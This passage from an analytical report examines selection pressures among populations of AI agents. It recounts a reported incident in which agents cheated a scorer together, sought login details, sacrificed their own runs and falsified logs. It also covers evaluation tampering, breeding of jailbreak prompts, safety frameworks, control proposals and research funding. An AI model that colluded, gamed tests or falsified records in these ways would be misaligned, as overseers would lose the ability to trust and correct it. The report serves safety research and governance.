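Imitation alone would not explain why nearly all of them mentioned the scorer. The 66 agents that wanted infrastructure or login details also fit the theory of instrumental convergence, since they sought resources useful for many purposes. Their final goal was apparently only to pass a test, or to help other agents pass it. Wijk and colleagues found very little reasoning about how to avoid human detection, and no sign of a plan to gain lasting power over humans.

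The way the board began also suggests that imitation was not the main cause. Agents had been leaving one another messages in June, but on July 6 OpenAI replaced the system they were using, which it says erased all of the messages. Two days later, agents in a new round of tests were communicating again. The agent that founded the main board did not know that others had started a separate one about five hours earlier. If the behavior had depended on copied messages, the deletion should have ended it, but similar agents with similar tasks invented it again.

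Some agents that ran into trouble deliberately ended their own runs or risked disabling themselves to send other agents information about the scorer. This conflicts with a simple prediction that agents will preserve themselves, but not with instrumental convergence in general, because an agent that expects to fail its task has little to gain by continuing. One agent described its remaining value as "already near zero".

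Hamilton's rule would also favor such sacrifices among identical copies, and about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on the same research model. But there is no evidence that selection among copies produced this willingness to help. One researcher mentioned that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, which is a simpler explanation.

Training might still have selected for the cheating. OpenAI has said that agents had been using unauthorized message boards during training since May. If those agents earned higher scores by cheating together, training could have strengthened that behavior, much as Christiano feared. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate how the behavior arose, so this is a guess. OpenAI could test it by giving the same impossible tasks to versions of the model saved before and after May and comparing how often they look for other agents.

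The attack therefore combined deliberate power-seeking with the spread of behavior between agents. The agents first looked for help because they were trying to pass, and they then found methods, assignments and other agents on the board. The power-seeking began on a small scale and for a trivial end, but it grew much larger because successful methods spread. Testing one agent alone would probably have revealed the cheating, but not what hundreds of agents could do together.

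The investigation also illustrates Christiano's point about automated defenses. The three investigators had far too many records to read themselves, so they relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that also ran about 5% of the agents in the attack. These assistants made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agents they were studying. The investigators found no case of an assistant lying, but they are not confident that they would have noticed.

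The board's effect is hard to estimate because the investigators studied only agents that had used it. They had no comparison group of agents that had impossible tasks but no contact with other agents. Repeating the tests in a fully sealed environment, and giving only half of the agents a message board, would show how many were willing to attack an outside target on their own.

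## Existing rules and proposals on replication and selection

Most rules on advanced AI concern what a single model can do. Some mention self-replication, but the rules mostly don't cover harm that builds up through selection in a population of AI systems.

### What developers and governments require

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a company policy on severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI applies its strictest rules to three "Tracked Categories": biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and the ability of AI to speed up AI research. A model that reaches the "High" level in any of these categories needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them even during development.

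OpenAI places self-replication in its Research Categories, which are separate from the areas it tracks. It describes the ability as surviving, replicating, resisting shutdown, acquiring resources and committing crimes that together cause severe harm, without using abilities from the tracked areas. The company promises to study this danger and develop better tests for it, and might track it later. For now, no level of this ability would by itself hold back a release.

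A danger becomes a Tracked Category in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework only if it has a plausible route to harm, the ability behind it can be measured, and the harm would be severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI judged that its account of how self-replication would cause harm was not yet mature enough to qualify. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critique published on LessWrong, rejects this approach because it protects only against dangers that somebody can describe in detail beforehand. The criticism applies even more strongly to selection. Carelessness that spreads through a population of agents does its harm gradually, people could reverse it at any stage, and no test of the underlying model would measure it.

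OpenAI's tracking of hacking skills partly covers self-replication, because a model needs those skills to spread by breaking into servers. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* placed its new model Astra at the Critical level for cybersecurity, because with the right tools it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Safeguards against that ability should also make it harder to use Astra as a worm, but they would do less to stop an agent that earned money and rented its own servers.

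OpenAI's framework may soon change. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that a revision was under way, but OpenAI still used the existing thresholds for Astra two weeks later.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company complies with a California law on advanced AI and with the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It covers four risks: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The chapter on these risks does not mention self-replication or selection. The closest match is one example in the highest of three tiers for loss of control, which describes a model that can acquire resources and expand its capacity while people try to stop it.

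The severe harms it covers include more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. The single-incident wording fits a worm better than it fits selection, whose harms may be spread across many incidents. If careless agents became common and caused a thousand separate accidents costing $2 million each, the total would be $2 billion, but no single accident would come near the threshold.

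The preamble to the EU's AI Act of 2024 lists models that copy themselves among the possible risks of general-purpose AI, but a preamble only explains a law and imposes no duties. The code of practice, which developers can follow to show compliance with the Act, includes self-replication among the abilities they should consider when looking for risks. Both texts describe self-replication as something a model can or cannot do.

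Anthropic and Google DeepMind once gave self-replication a more prominent place in their safety frameworks. Google DeepMind's first framework, published in May 2024, had a threshold for a model that could acquire resources and run extra copies of itself on rented hardware, but the company dropped it in February 2025. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced its threshold for autonomous replication with a "checkpoint" that led to further testing but did not automatically require stronger safeguards. Both companies have revised their frameworks since, so these changes show only which way they were moving at the time. Both changes came well before Palisade's self-replication tests, whose results seem a good reason to reconsider them.

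### Testing whether a deployment can evolve

Rana and Singh argue that existing rules, including the AI Act and the risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, do not specify when a fixed AI system becomes a population of changing agents. They cite *Continual Harness*, a 2026 project in which an agent revises its own prompt, skills and memory during one unbroken run. They propose adding an "evolvability risk assessment" that covers five properties of the whole deployment.

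Suppose a furniture shop has forty AI agents that sell tables by email. The agents rewrite their own prompts. Every Monday, a script shuts down the ten that sold least and starts ten new ones with the prompts and notes of the ten that sold most. The table applies Rana and Singh's properties to this shop. Its second row mentions an adapter, which is a small set of extra weights that adjusts a model for a particular job.

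| Property | What counts | The furniture shop |
|---|---|---|
| Replication | Agents copy themselves, or new ones start automatically | Yes, by means of the script |
| Heredity | Prompts, memories, adapters, tools, code or policies persist | Yes, prompts and notes |
| Variation | Rewriting, further training, merging models, making tools or self-modification | Yes, agents rewrite their prompts |
| Selection | Rewards, test scores, engagement, market performance, survival or evasion | Yes, weekly sales |
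| Access | Browsers, command lines, cloud computing, robots or an institution's procedures | Limited to emails, discounts and orders |

The shop's agents can therefore evolve, although the model behind them never changes. They cannot start copies outside the shop, so this is a breeder setting and the immediate danger is to the shop's customers. If agents that exaggerate sell more tables, exaggeration will spread. OpenAI's two frameworks help little here, because they concern the models OpenAI develops, and this selection happens at a business that is OpenAI's customer.

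Rana and Singh do not say how to combine the five answers into a decision. Almost any business that saves its best prompts and keeps improving them would show heredity, variation and selection, and a regulator could not investigate every such business. A sensible starting point would be deployments whose agents can obtain computing power or start copies without approval, since those could move from a breeder setting to an ecosystem setting. The assessment also cannot replace the existing tests, because it would miss a worm whose copies are all identical.

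### Keeping control of copying

According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Müller and colleagues' main recommendation is to keep the reproduction of AI systems under centralized human control that is "absolute and complete". They warn that with any weaker control, selection would most strongly favor whatever helps a system escape it.

Rana and Singh suggest more specific conditions for releasing an agent. It should not be able to acquire cloud computing or deploy itself without supervision. It should run in a sandbox, an environment closed off from other systems, and pass predefined shutdown tests that check whether it still accepts correction in unfamiliar conditions. Each variant should also carry a signature that people can revoke. In ordinary software, a digital signature is a code that only its owner can produce but any computer can check. If servers refused to run agents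 without a valid signature, revoking one would stop every agent that used it from starting again.

At the furniture shop, central control would take a manager only a few minutes each Monday to approve the ten new agents. But if the manager just approved the top sellers, selection would work exactly as it did before.

Control is much harder outside a single company. Once a developer has published a model's weights, anyone can download them, remove the signature and run the model on a machine that never checks for one. The developer cannot recall those copies, and could not recall a worm running on hijacked television boxes either. Complete control would require some authority over every computer able to run a capable model, which will include more household devices as small models improve. Few people would accept so much surveillance, and whoever ran it would have enormous power.

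An imperfect control can still be enough if it keeps R below 1 for every variant. If unwanted agents have an R of 5, a control that stops 90% of their copies reduces R to 0.5. But if half of a variant's copies get past the control, its R is still 2.5 and it can keep spreading.

Doctors treat HIV with several drugs at once because a virus that resists one is usually still vulnerable to the others. Similarly, if one AI agent in 10,000 can evade one control, one in 10,000 can evade another, and the two abilities are independent, only one in 100 million can evade both. The comparison fails if a single trick defeats both controls, or if agents can work out how to evade them instead of depending on chance variation. Even so, several different controls seem a more realistic aim than one perfect control.

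### Keeping records of descent

Müller and colleagues also propose that people treat model variants as genetic material. Rana and Singh build on this by proposing that developers of high-impact agents be required to record the lineage of the agents' system prompts, memories, tools, adapters and deployment settings. The requirement would also cover merged models, which combine the weights of several models, and reward models, which score another model's outputs during training.

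At the furniture shop, such a record would show which prompt each agent inherited, what it changed and how many tables it sold. If a customer complained that an agent had invented a deadline for a discount, the manager could find the prompt where the deadline first appeared and shut down every agent descended from it.

The records would also help the manager find out why the deadline had spread, which a count of the agents using it cannot show. Agents that used it may have sold more and left more copies, in which case the shop should change what it rewards. Or the model may tend to add deadlines whenever it rewrites a sales prompt, in which case the shop should change how agents revise their prompts.

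The records would miss many lines of descent. Someone who merges two downloaded models at home may not know their history and has little reason to report the result. A competitor who reads a successful prompt and writes a similar one leaves no trace of the connection. Keeping every old version of an agent's memory would also create a privacy risk, because those memories can contain private information about customers.

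Agents must not be able to edit the records of their actions. During the attack on Hugging Face, some of OpenAI's agents falsified their logs. The independent logging of risky tool use that Rana and Singh call for would help, provided the logs are kept on a system the agents cannot reach.

### Changing what selection rewards

Even if copying and heredity continue, people can still change which variants succeed. Harris recommends basing reproduction on objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined computing task, so that systems gain nothing by deceiving human judges. This suits work that a computer can check, such as sorting a list.

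Harris counts attempts to gauge a system's alignment as human judgment, so a strict reading of his advice would rule out choosing the systems that seem best behaved. Yet Boudry's case for optimism depends on companies making that choice. To select for honesty or restraint, developers who followed Harris would have to turn it into a task with a checkable answer, and nobody knows how to do this for more than a few narrow kinds of behavior.

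Each sale the furniture shop counts depends on a customer's judgment, which the agent may have influenced with a false promise, so the measure is less objective than it looks. Suppose that exaggerating agents sell 110 tables each and customers return 15% of them, while honest agents sell 100 each and customers return 5%. The exaggerating agents sell 10% more, but customers keep an average of 93.5 of their tables, compared with 95 of the honest agents' tables. A shop that counted only the tables customers kept would therefore narrowly favor the honest agents.

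The better measure takes longer. If returns arrive over four weeks and the shop keeps copying the agents that sell the most every Monday, the exaggerators can spread for four rounds before the correct figures are in. If they leave 10% more copies than the honest agents each round, their ratio to the honest agents grows by 46%. The shop could wait for the returns before copying any agents, but it would then have 13 rounds of improvement a year instead of 52, and a competitor might not wait.

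Agents can also game objective measures. An agent might improve its score by making returns difficult, much as one agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine tampered with its own evaluation. Objective scoring protects against flattery, but people still have to guard it against tampering.

Harris also thinks it may help to limit how much fitness any system can have. In his model, a limit does not prevent deception by itself, but it could if honest systems were able to reach it. For example, the shop might give one new copy to every agent whose customers keep at least 90 tables, and no more than one however many it sells. An agent that could already sell 90 honestly would then gain nothing from dishonesty, though a weaker agent would still benefit from it.

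Hendrycks groups his remedies under objectives, internal safety and institutions. Work on objectives means designing what AIs are intrinsically motivated to do. He does not expect this to be enough, because objectives cannot select against all deception, so he adds internal constraints on what a system may do and inspection of its inner workings. Inspection could find faults that never show in test results, the kind Müller and colleagues fear breeders will miss. But a developer that kept the models that passed inspection would again be selecting, partly for faults that inspectors cannot see.

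Hendrycks's institutional proposals include regulation and an "AI Leviathan", a coalition of cooperative AIs that would restrain selfish ones. The name comes from Thomas Hobbes's image of a state strong enough to keep the peace. This might work against a scattered population of rogue agents, but people would find it hard to restrain a coalition powerful enough to control every other AI. Selection could also continue inside the coalition, favoring members that gained the most from it and contributed the least.

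Hendrycks's argument about competition implies that the first two remedies depend on the third, because good objectives and constraints will last only if competitors adopt them too.

### Companies that gain by staying out

Safeguards use resources that a rival without them can put to other uses. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used. If that applied to all of a company's agents, a rival without monitoring could run six agents for every five with the same computing power. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI also says that suspending the training and evaluation of its most capable models put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it did not know whether other laboratories had comparable standards. Anthropic delayed the initial training of new advanced models by six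 weeks. Companies are evidently willing to bear some of these losses, but they can end a voluntary pause when they no longer are.

The usual solution is a rule that binds everyone, so that nobody loses by being careful. BusinessToday's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* reports that OpenAI supports international standards for this reason and wants the discussions to cover both open and closed models. The company also says nobody should pursue fully autonomous self-improvement, in which AI develops better AI without human direction, unless it can be done safely. Such a rule would restrict the lineages of self-designing programs that Harris models, but not the furniture shop.

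Later in 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, made a more detailed proposal. As InfoCom describes it, companies would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards each time their models passed an agreed level of capability. OpenAI would set the levels partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and does not capture the gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's own figures because the company calculates them with internal code. The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the limits.

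Even a perfect measurement of perplexity would not detect selection among prompts. If the furniture shop spent a year selecting its agents' prompts for higher sales, it would still be using the same model, with the same perplexity.

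## Whether safety research pays these dynamics enough attention

Nobody will find such changes without looking for them, and the furniture shop has little reason to look. Whether researchers do enough of this work depends on what "enough" means. It could mean effort in proportion to the risk, effort where it achieves the most, or effort on whatever other people leave undone.

A simple model combines the three. Let $r$ be the harm we expect from a problem, $n$ the number of people working on it, and $t$ the share of the harm that each doubling of $n$ would prevent. Then

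$$\text{value of one more person}\propto\frac{r\,t}{n}$$

People are well distributed when one more person would achieve the same amount on every problem. If one problem carries a tenth of the risk of another and is just as tractable, it should have a tenth as many people. If it has only a fiftieth as many, one more person achieves five times as much on it as on the bigger problem. The model shows that a small field isn't necessarily neglected, though it doesn't hold where the first few people can achieve nothing.

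For selection among AI systems, $r$ and $t$ are matters of opinion, and no one appears to have published a count of the people or papers devoted to this selection. The closest counts are of research on groups of AIs, which covers many topics besides selection.

### Counting papers and people

Arb Research publishes an annual survey of the field. For the *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, its reviewers went through a year of alignment papers and forum posts and sorted the results into research agendas, spending about two hours on each agenda. Excluding entries for whole companies, the table on the Shallow Review website lists 74 agendas with 772 outputs.

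Six of the agendas, with 62 outputs (8% of the total), are in a category called "Multi-agent first". Four of those six are mainly about whose values an AI should follow or how AIs should fit into human institutions. The other two, with 24 outputs (3%), are about aligning several AIs at once. None of the 74 agendas is specifically about selection, although the theory agenda for multiple AIs uses evolutionary game theory.

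| Agenda | What researchers study | Outputs | Estimated full-time staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory for aligning multiple AIs | How groups of AIs will behave | 12 | 10 |
| Tools for aligning multiple AIs | Ways to test and audit groups of AIs | 12 | 10–15 |
| Supervising AIs improving AIs | Drift in the behavior of systems that change themselves or others | 8 | 1–10 |
| Self-replication evals | Whether an AI can copy itself | 3 | 10–20 |
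| RL safety | Faulty rewards, and AIs that exploit them | 11 | 20–70 |
| Control | Safe use of AIs that may be working against their operators | 22 | 5–50 |
| AI deception evals | Whether AIs deceive people | 13 | 30–80 |
| AI scheming evals | Whether AIs hide long-term aims of their own | 7 | 30–60 |
| Sparse coding | The features that a model represents internally | 44 | 50–100 |

These figures are rough. The estimate for control covers a tenfold range, and someone who works on two agendas may count towards both. A commenter from AE Studio reported that all three outputs listed in the organization's entry had invented titles, although the links were correct. The reviewers also left out most work on policy, strategy and indirect risks, so the count would often miss research on races between companies or on gradual disempowerment.

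### Funding for multi-agent safety

On June 11, 2026, Google DeepMind, Schmidt Sciences, the Cooperative AI Foundation, Google.org and the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency announced up to $10 million for research on the safety of large groups of agents. In *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026), Google DeepMind says its previous decade of work focused on individual models. Each award can be up to $300,000 or up to $1 million, depending on its tier, according to the University at Albany's notice to possible applicants, *Schmidt Sciences and Others*. The funders expect to name the recipients in autumn 2026.

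The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety* argues that work on individual models is not enough. The foundation expects market forces to solve some multi-agent problems and wants to fund work on the rest. Markets will probably solve only some of the problems that selection causes. The furniture shop would want to know if its own agents were driving customers away. It would gain much less from finding out whether a thousand shops, all copying the agents that sell the most, are together selecting for agents that mislead the public, and its competitors could use the findings for free.

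The Albany notice mentions emergent behaviors, collective risks and coordination challenges. That description covers projects on selection, but also projects on other problems, such as agents failing to agree on a delivery time. The call will therefore spend at most $10 million on selection, and the amount could be far less.

Other funding is smaller or harder to attribute to this area. The Cooperative AI Foundation (2025) lists a grant of $150,974 for a New York University project on agents that adapt quickly to unfamiliar partners. The Foresight Institute's *Request for Proposals* on multi-agent security puts the institute's total awards at $4.5 million to $5.5 million a year, but some of that money may go to other areas.

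Official research plans also cover populations of agents. Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) has a section on monitoring the AI ecosystem, and a companion report on managing the risks of agents includes "Multi-Agent Stability" among its ten principles. Another principle is that agents should have a traceable identity, which would make it easier to record which agents descend from which. These plans may lead to work on selection, but they are weak evidence that anyone is doing it yet.

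### What researchers feared in 2020

An older record of opinion about $r$ comes from *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, 2021). In August 2020, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett asked 135 researchers in AI safety and governance to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. The 75 who replied gave a probability for each of several ways it might have happened.

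The survey described five scenarios:

- One hostile AI quickly becomes able to dominate the world.
- Several AIs that training has accidentally made influence-seeking fail together.
- AIs pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about.
- AI makes a war between humans much worse.
- Somebody deliberately misuses AI.

The second and third scenarios came from Christiano's *What failure looks like*. The median answer for each of the five was between 10% and 12.5%, while the median for "other scenarios" was 20%. When Clarke and colleagues added up each person's answers for the first three, which all involve misaligned AIs, the median total was 50%.

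The medians don't show how widely respondents disagreed. For each scenario, at least one respondent gave a probability of 70% or more, and the median confidence was only 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. Since entering the field, 69% of respondents had lowered their estimate for the first scenario, which had received far more scrutiny than the others.

Selection among deployed AIs was not one of the options. Some respondents may have had it in mind when they chose "other scenarios", but the published summary does not list their comments. Clarke and colleagues add that most of the scenarios in those comments had no public write-up. Respondents assigned a fifth of the probability to these largely unexplored futures, which was a good reason for the field to explore more of them. The survey offers no further evidence on the question about selection, because respondents answered before Hendrycks's 2023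 paper and before companies used language models as agents on any scale.

### Research on self-replication

Researchers have studied AI systems' ability to replicate in some depth. Black and colleagues built 86 tasks for *RepliBench* and tested five leading models on them. Guan and colleagues, along with the groups at Fudan University, Palisade Research and Anthropic, have since tested larger parts of the replication process.

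The Shallow Review's count of three outputs for 2025 understates this effort. Once a test exists, a few people can run it on every new model, as the UK's AI Security Institute did to follow progress from 2023 to 2025. Interpretability researchers, by contrast, may have to start again when a new kind of model appears. The research seems roughly adequate, judged by how much a reader can now learn about whether AIs can copy themselves. Developers may act on it too little, since OpenAI does not track self-replication as a separate danger, but more tests alone would not change that.

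The reproduction number depends on removal as well as copying, and there is less evidence about removal. Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for detecting an intrusion, but that figure is for companies' security in general. It would be useful to know how long administrators take to find a language model running without authorization, and how often they miss a copy.

It would also be useful to know whether copies that escape detection produce more copies that are hard to find. Experimenters could test this on an isolated network like the one Guan and colleagues used. They could remove whatever an ordinary scanner finds each day, let the survivors multiply, and compare their descendants with those of a worm whose copies were removed at random. If both groups were equally easy to find after a week, one of the main reasons to worry about escaped AIs would be weaker.

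### The case that selection is neglected

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) make the fullest argument that safety research neglects these dynamics. Their report, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, has contributors from about thirty institutions and describes the risks from groups of advanced agents as "systematically underappreciated and understudied". They argue that developers build and test AI systems in isolation, although those systems will soon interact. They give two understandable reasons for this: large groups of advanced agents were still rare, and even a single agent presents many unsolved problems. The Cooperative AI Foundation, which published the report, also funds such research, so it has an interest in the conclusion.

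One of the experiments in the report shows how much a test of a single step can miss. Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles, and after each rewrite they checked whether the model could still answer ten factual questions about the original. It got about 96% right at first but less than 60% by the eighth rewrite. If the rate of loss was constant, each rewrite removed only about 6% of the remaining correct answers, so a test of a single rewrite would have shown a score of about 90%, which might have seemed good enough. The researchers kept every version, so selection played no part and the whole decline came from transmission, in the terms of the Price equation.

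Hammond and colleagues list selection pressures as one of seven risk factors in their report. They distinguish these from competitive pressures, which can exist even when nothing adapts. They also distinguish training, which shapes one model, from the choices of developers, customers and regulators, which determine which models people keep using and copying.

They see three ways these pressures could produce bad results. Competition could favor habits such as aggression, deception and spite. Models could absorb harmful habits from human writing, such as assuming that one side's gain must be the other's loss. And agents that keep exploiting one another's weaknesses could acquire abilities nobody intended. In a 2019 experiment they cite, agents playing hide-and-seek against each other learned to use tools.

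Hammond and colleagues also list questions that were largely unanswered when they wrote, including whether agents become more hostile when rewarded for beating others rather than for their own results. Simple arithmetic suggests that the number of rivals matters. Suppose that if an agent cooperates with a rival, each gains three points, and if it sabotages the rival, it gains one point and the rival loses two. An agent rewarded for its own score cooperates, but one rewarded for its lead over a single rival prefers sabotage, which puts it three points ahead, whereas cooperation leaves them level.

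Now suppose there are nineteen rivals, the agent's choice affects only one of them, and its reward is its lead over their average score. Cooperation gives it a lead of 2.84 points and sabotage only 1.11, so sabotage is no longer the better choice. This kind of spite should therefore be a greater danger in a market with two or three large competitors than in a crowded one. Only experiments can show whether a language model would learn to act this way, and whether the behavior would persist through further training. El and Zou also trained models to compete, but did not set out to compare relative rewards with absolute ones.

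Another proposal is to measure the intensity of selection, which is how quickly agents adopt their peers' successful behavior or how quickly users and developers replace less successful agents. Researchers can do this, but each result usually applies to only one population. Without such measurements, nobody knows whether the 10% advantage in this report's invented firm is typical of real businesses or ten times too high.

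But much of this program concerns training. Hammond and colleagues regard training as the most obvious selection pressure on today's most powerful systems and say that replacement after deployment could become more relevant. An experiment on competitive training could answer several of their questions and still provide no evidence about a company that changes its agents' prompts every week.

### Work on evolving prompts and agents

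Researchers know a good deal about how to breed prompts on purpose. Pilgrim and colleagues describe two tools, PromptBreeder and EvoPrompt, that rewrite prompts and keep the versions that do best at a chosen task. A third, AutoDAN, breeds prompts that get past a model's safeguards. The developers of these tools intended selection to happen and specified the goal. Pilgrim and colleagues ran their simulated market because they found that arguments about AIs evolving without a specified goal were largely "in the abstract".

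Security researchers have also begun to study agents that change themselves. In *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems*, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) divide such an agent into five parts and its development into five stages. They judge that 17 of the 25 combinations face critical threats with no effective defense, seven have insufficient defenses, and one has a partial defense. These counts depend on the researchers' own ratings and on how they chose the parts and stages.

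They also tried 40 attacks on Hermes, an open-source system whose agents can make lasting changes to themselves. All 40 persisted through the system's self-modification, although the paper also credits a built-in security scanner with blocking one of them. An attack that would once have ended with a single conversation could therefore become part of the agent.

This work is valuable, but it mostly concerns harm that an attacker intends. Lin and colleagues also define self-evolving agents narrowly, as agents that decide for themselves when to evolve and what to change. The silent calculators in the simulated market decided neither, so they would not qualify. Research on self-evolving agents can therefore miss a population in which no agent changes itself.

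### The case against neglect

Selection is a fairly well-known idea in AI safety. The research group AI Impacts includes it in a list of standard arguments for existential risk from AI. Researchers also study many of the same problems under other names.

One of those names is reward hacking, in which an agent earns a reward without doing the task the reward was meant to encourage. Another is Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes a worse guide to what people care about once they optimize for it. Research on races between AI companies and on gradual disempowerment covers competition among firms. Someone who counted only papers with "selection" or "evolution" in the title would miss most of this work.

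Pilgrim and colleagues accept that their token market looks somewhat like reward hacking, but point out that they never specified a reward. This matters for testing, because researchers typically look for reward hacking by giving one agent a task and a score and watching for cheating. The silent calculators would have passed such a test because they had no score to cheat on. Goodhart's law does apply to the firm that uses profit to measure how good its agents are. A manager who knew the law could have predicted that the most profitable agents might not be the most accurate.

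The existing ideas therefore explain the outcome well enough, and a new theory of selection might add little. But a manager can't use these ideas to work out how fast accuracy will fall, or in which jobs cost and quality are correlated. Both depend on the particular models and markets, and have to be measured.

Deliberate power-seeking might still deserve priority if it is more likely to cause a catastrophe or could cause one sooner. The Shallow Review estimates that 65 to 190 people in total work on the agendas on control, deception and scheming, while 20 to 25 work on the two agendas on aligning multiple AIs. If both problems are equally tractable, this split is right when power-seeking carries roughly 3 to 10 times as much risk as everything that could go wrong among groups of AIs.

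Many reasonable people would accept a ratio in that range, so these figures do not show that multi-agent safety as a whole is neglected. The level of attention to selection is harder to defend, because only some of those 20 to 25 people can be working on it. The current division of researchers makes sense only if power-seeking is more dangerous than selection by a larger factor, and nobody knows how much larger.

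Speed is a better argument for putting power-seeking first. A system that takes power suddenly may leave no time for more research, whereas people could study a slow decline in the quality of agents as it happened. But this assumes that they would notice the decline before the agents became too important to replace.

### The price of finding out

Selection deserves more attention than it gets, and the best reason to think so is that experiments on it are cheap. The simulated market produced 15,000 answers averaging a little over 300 tokens, or roughly five million tokens in all. A small team could repeat the experiment with other models and other kinds of work, and run it for hundreds of rounds. In the model at the start of this section, such a problem has a high $t$ and a low $n$, so one more person could be worth a great deal even if $r$ is modest. If the harmful effects proved weak or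 rare, the team could stop after spending very little.

Finding out what happens in real businesses would be more expensive. Hammond and colleagues call for studies of how well simulations match actual deployments. To study selection this way, researchers would need companies' records of which prompts and agents they kept, which they dropped, and why. Few outsiders can get such records, and a company that overwrites its old prompts cannot recover them. Funders could start by paying a few companies to save these records.
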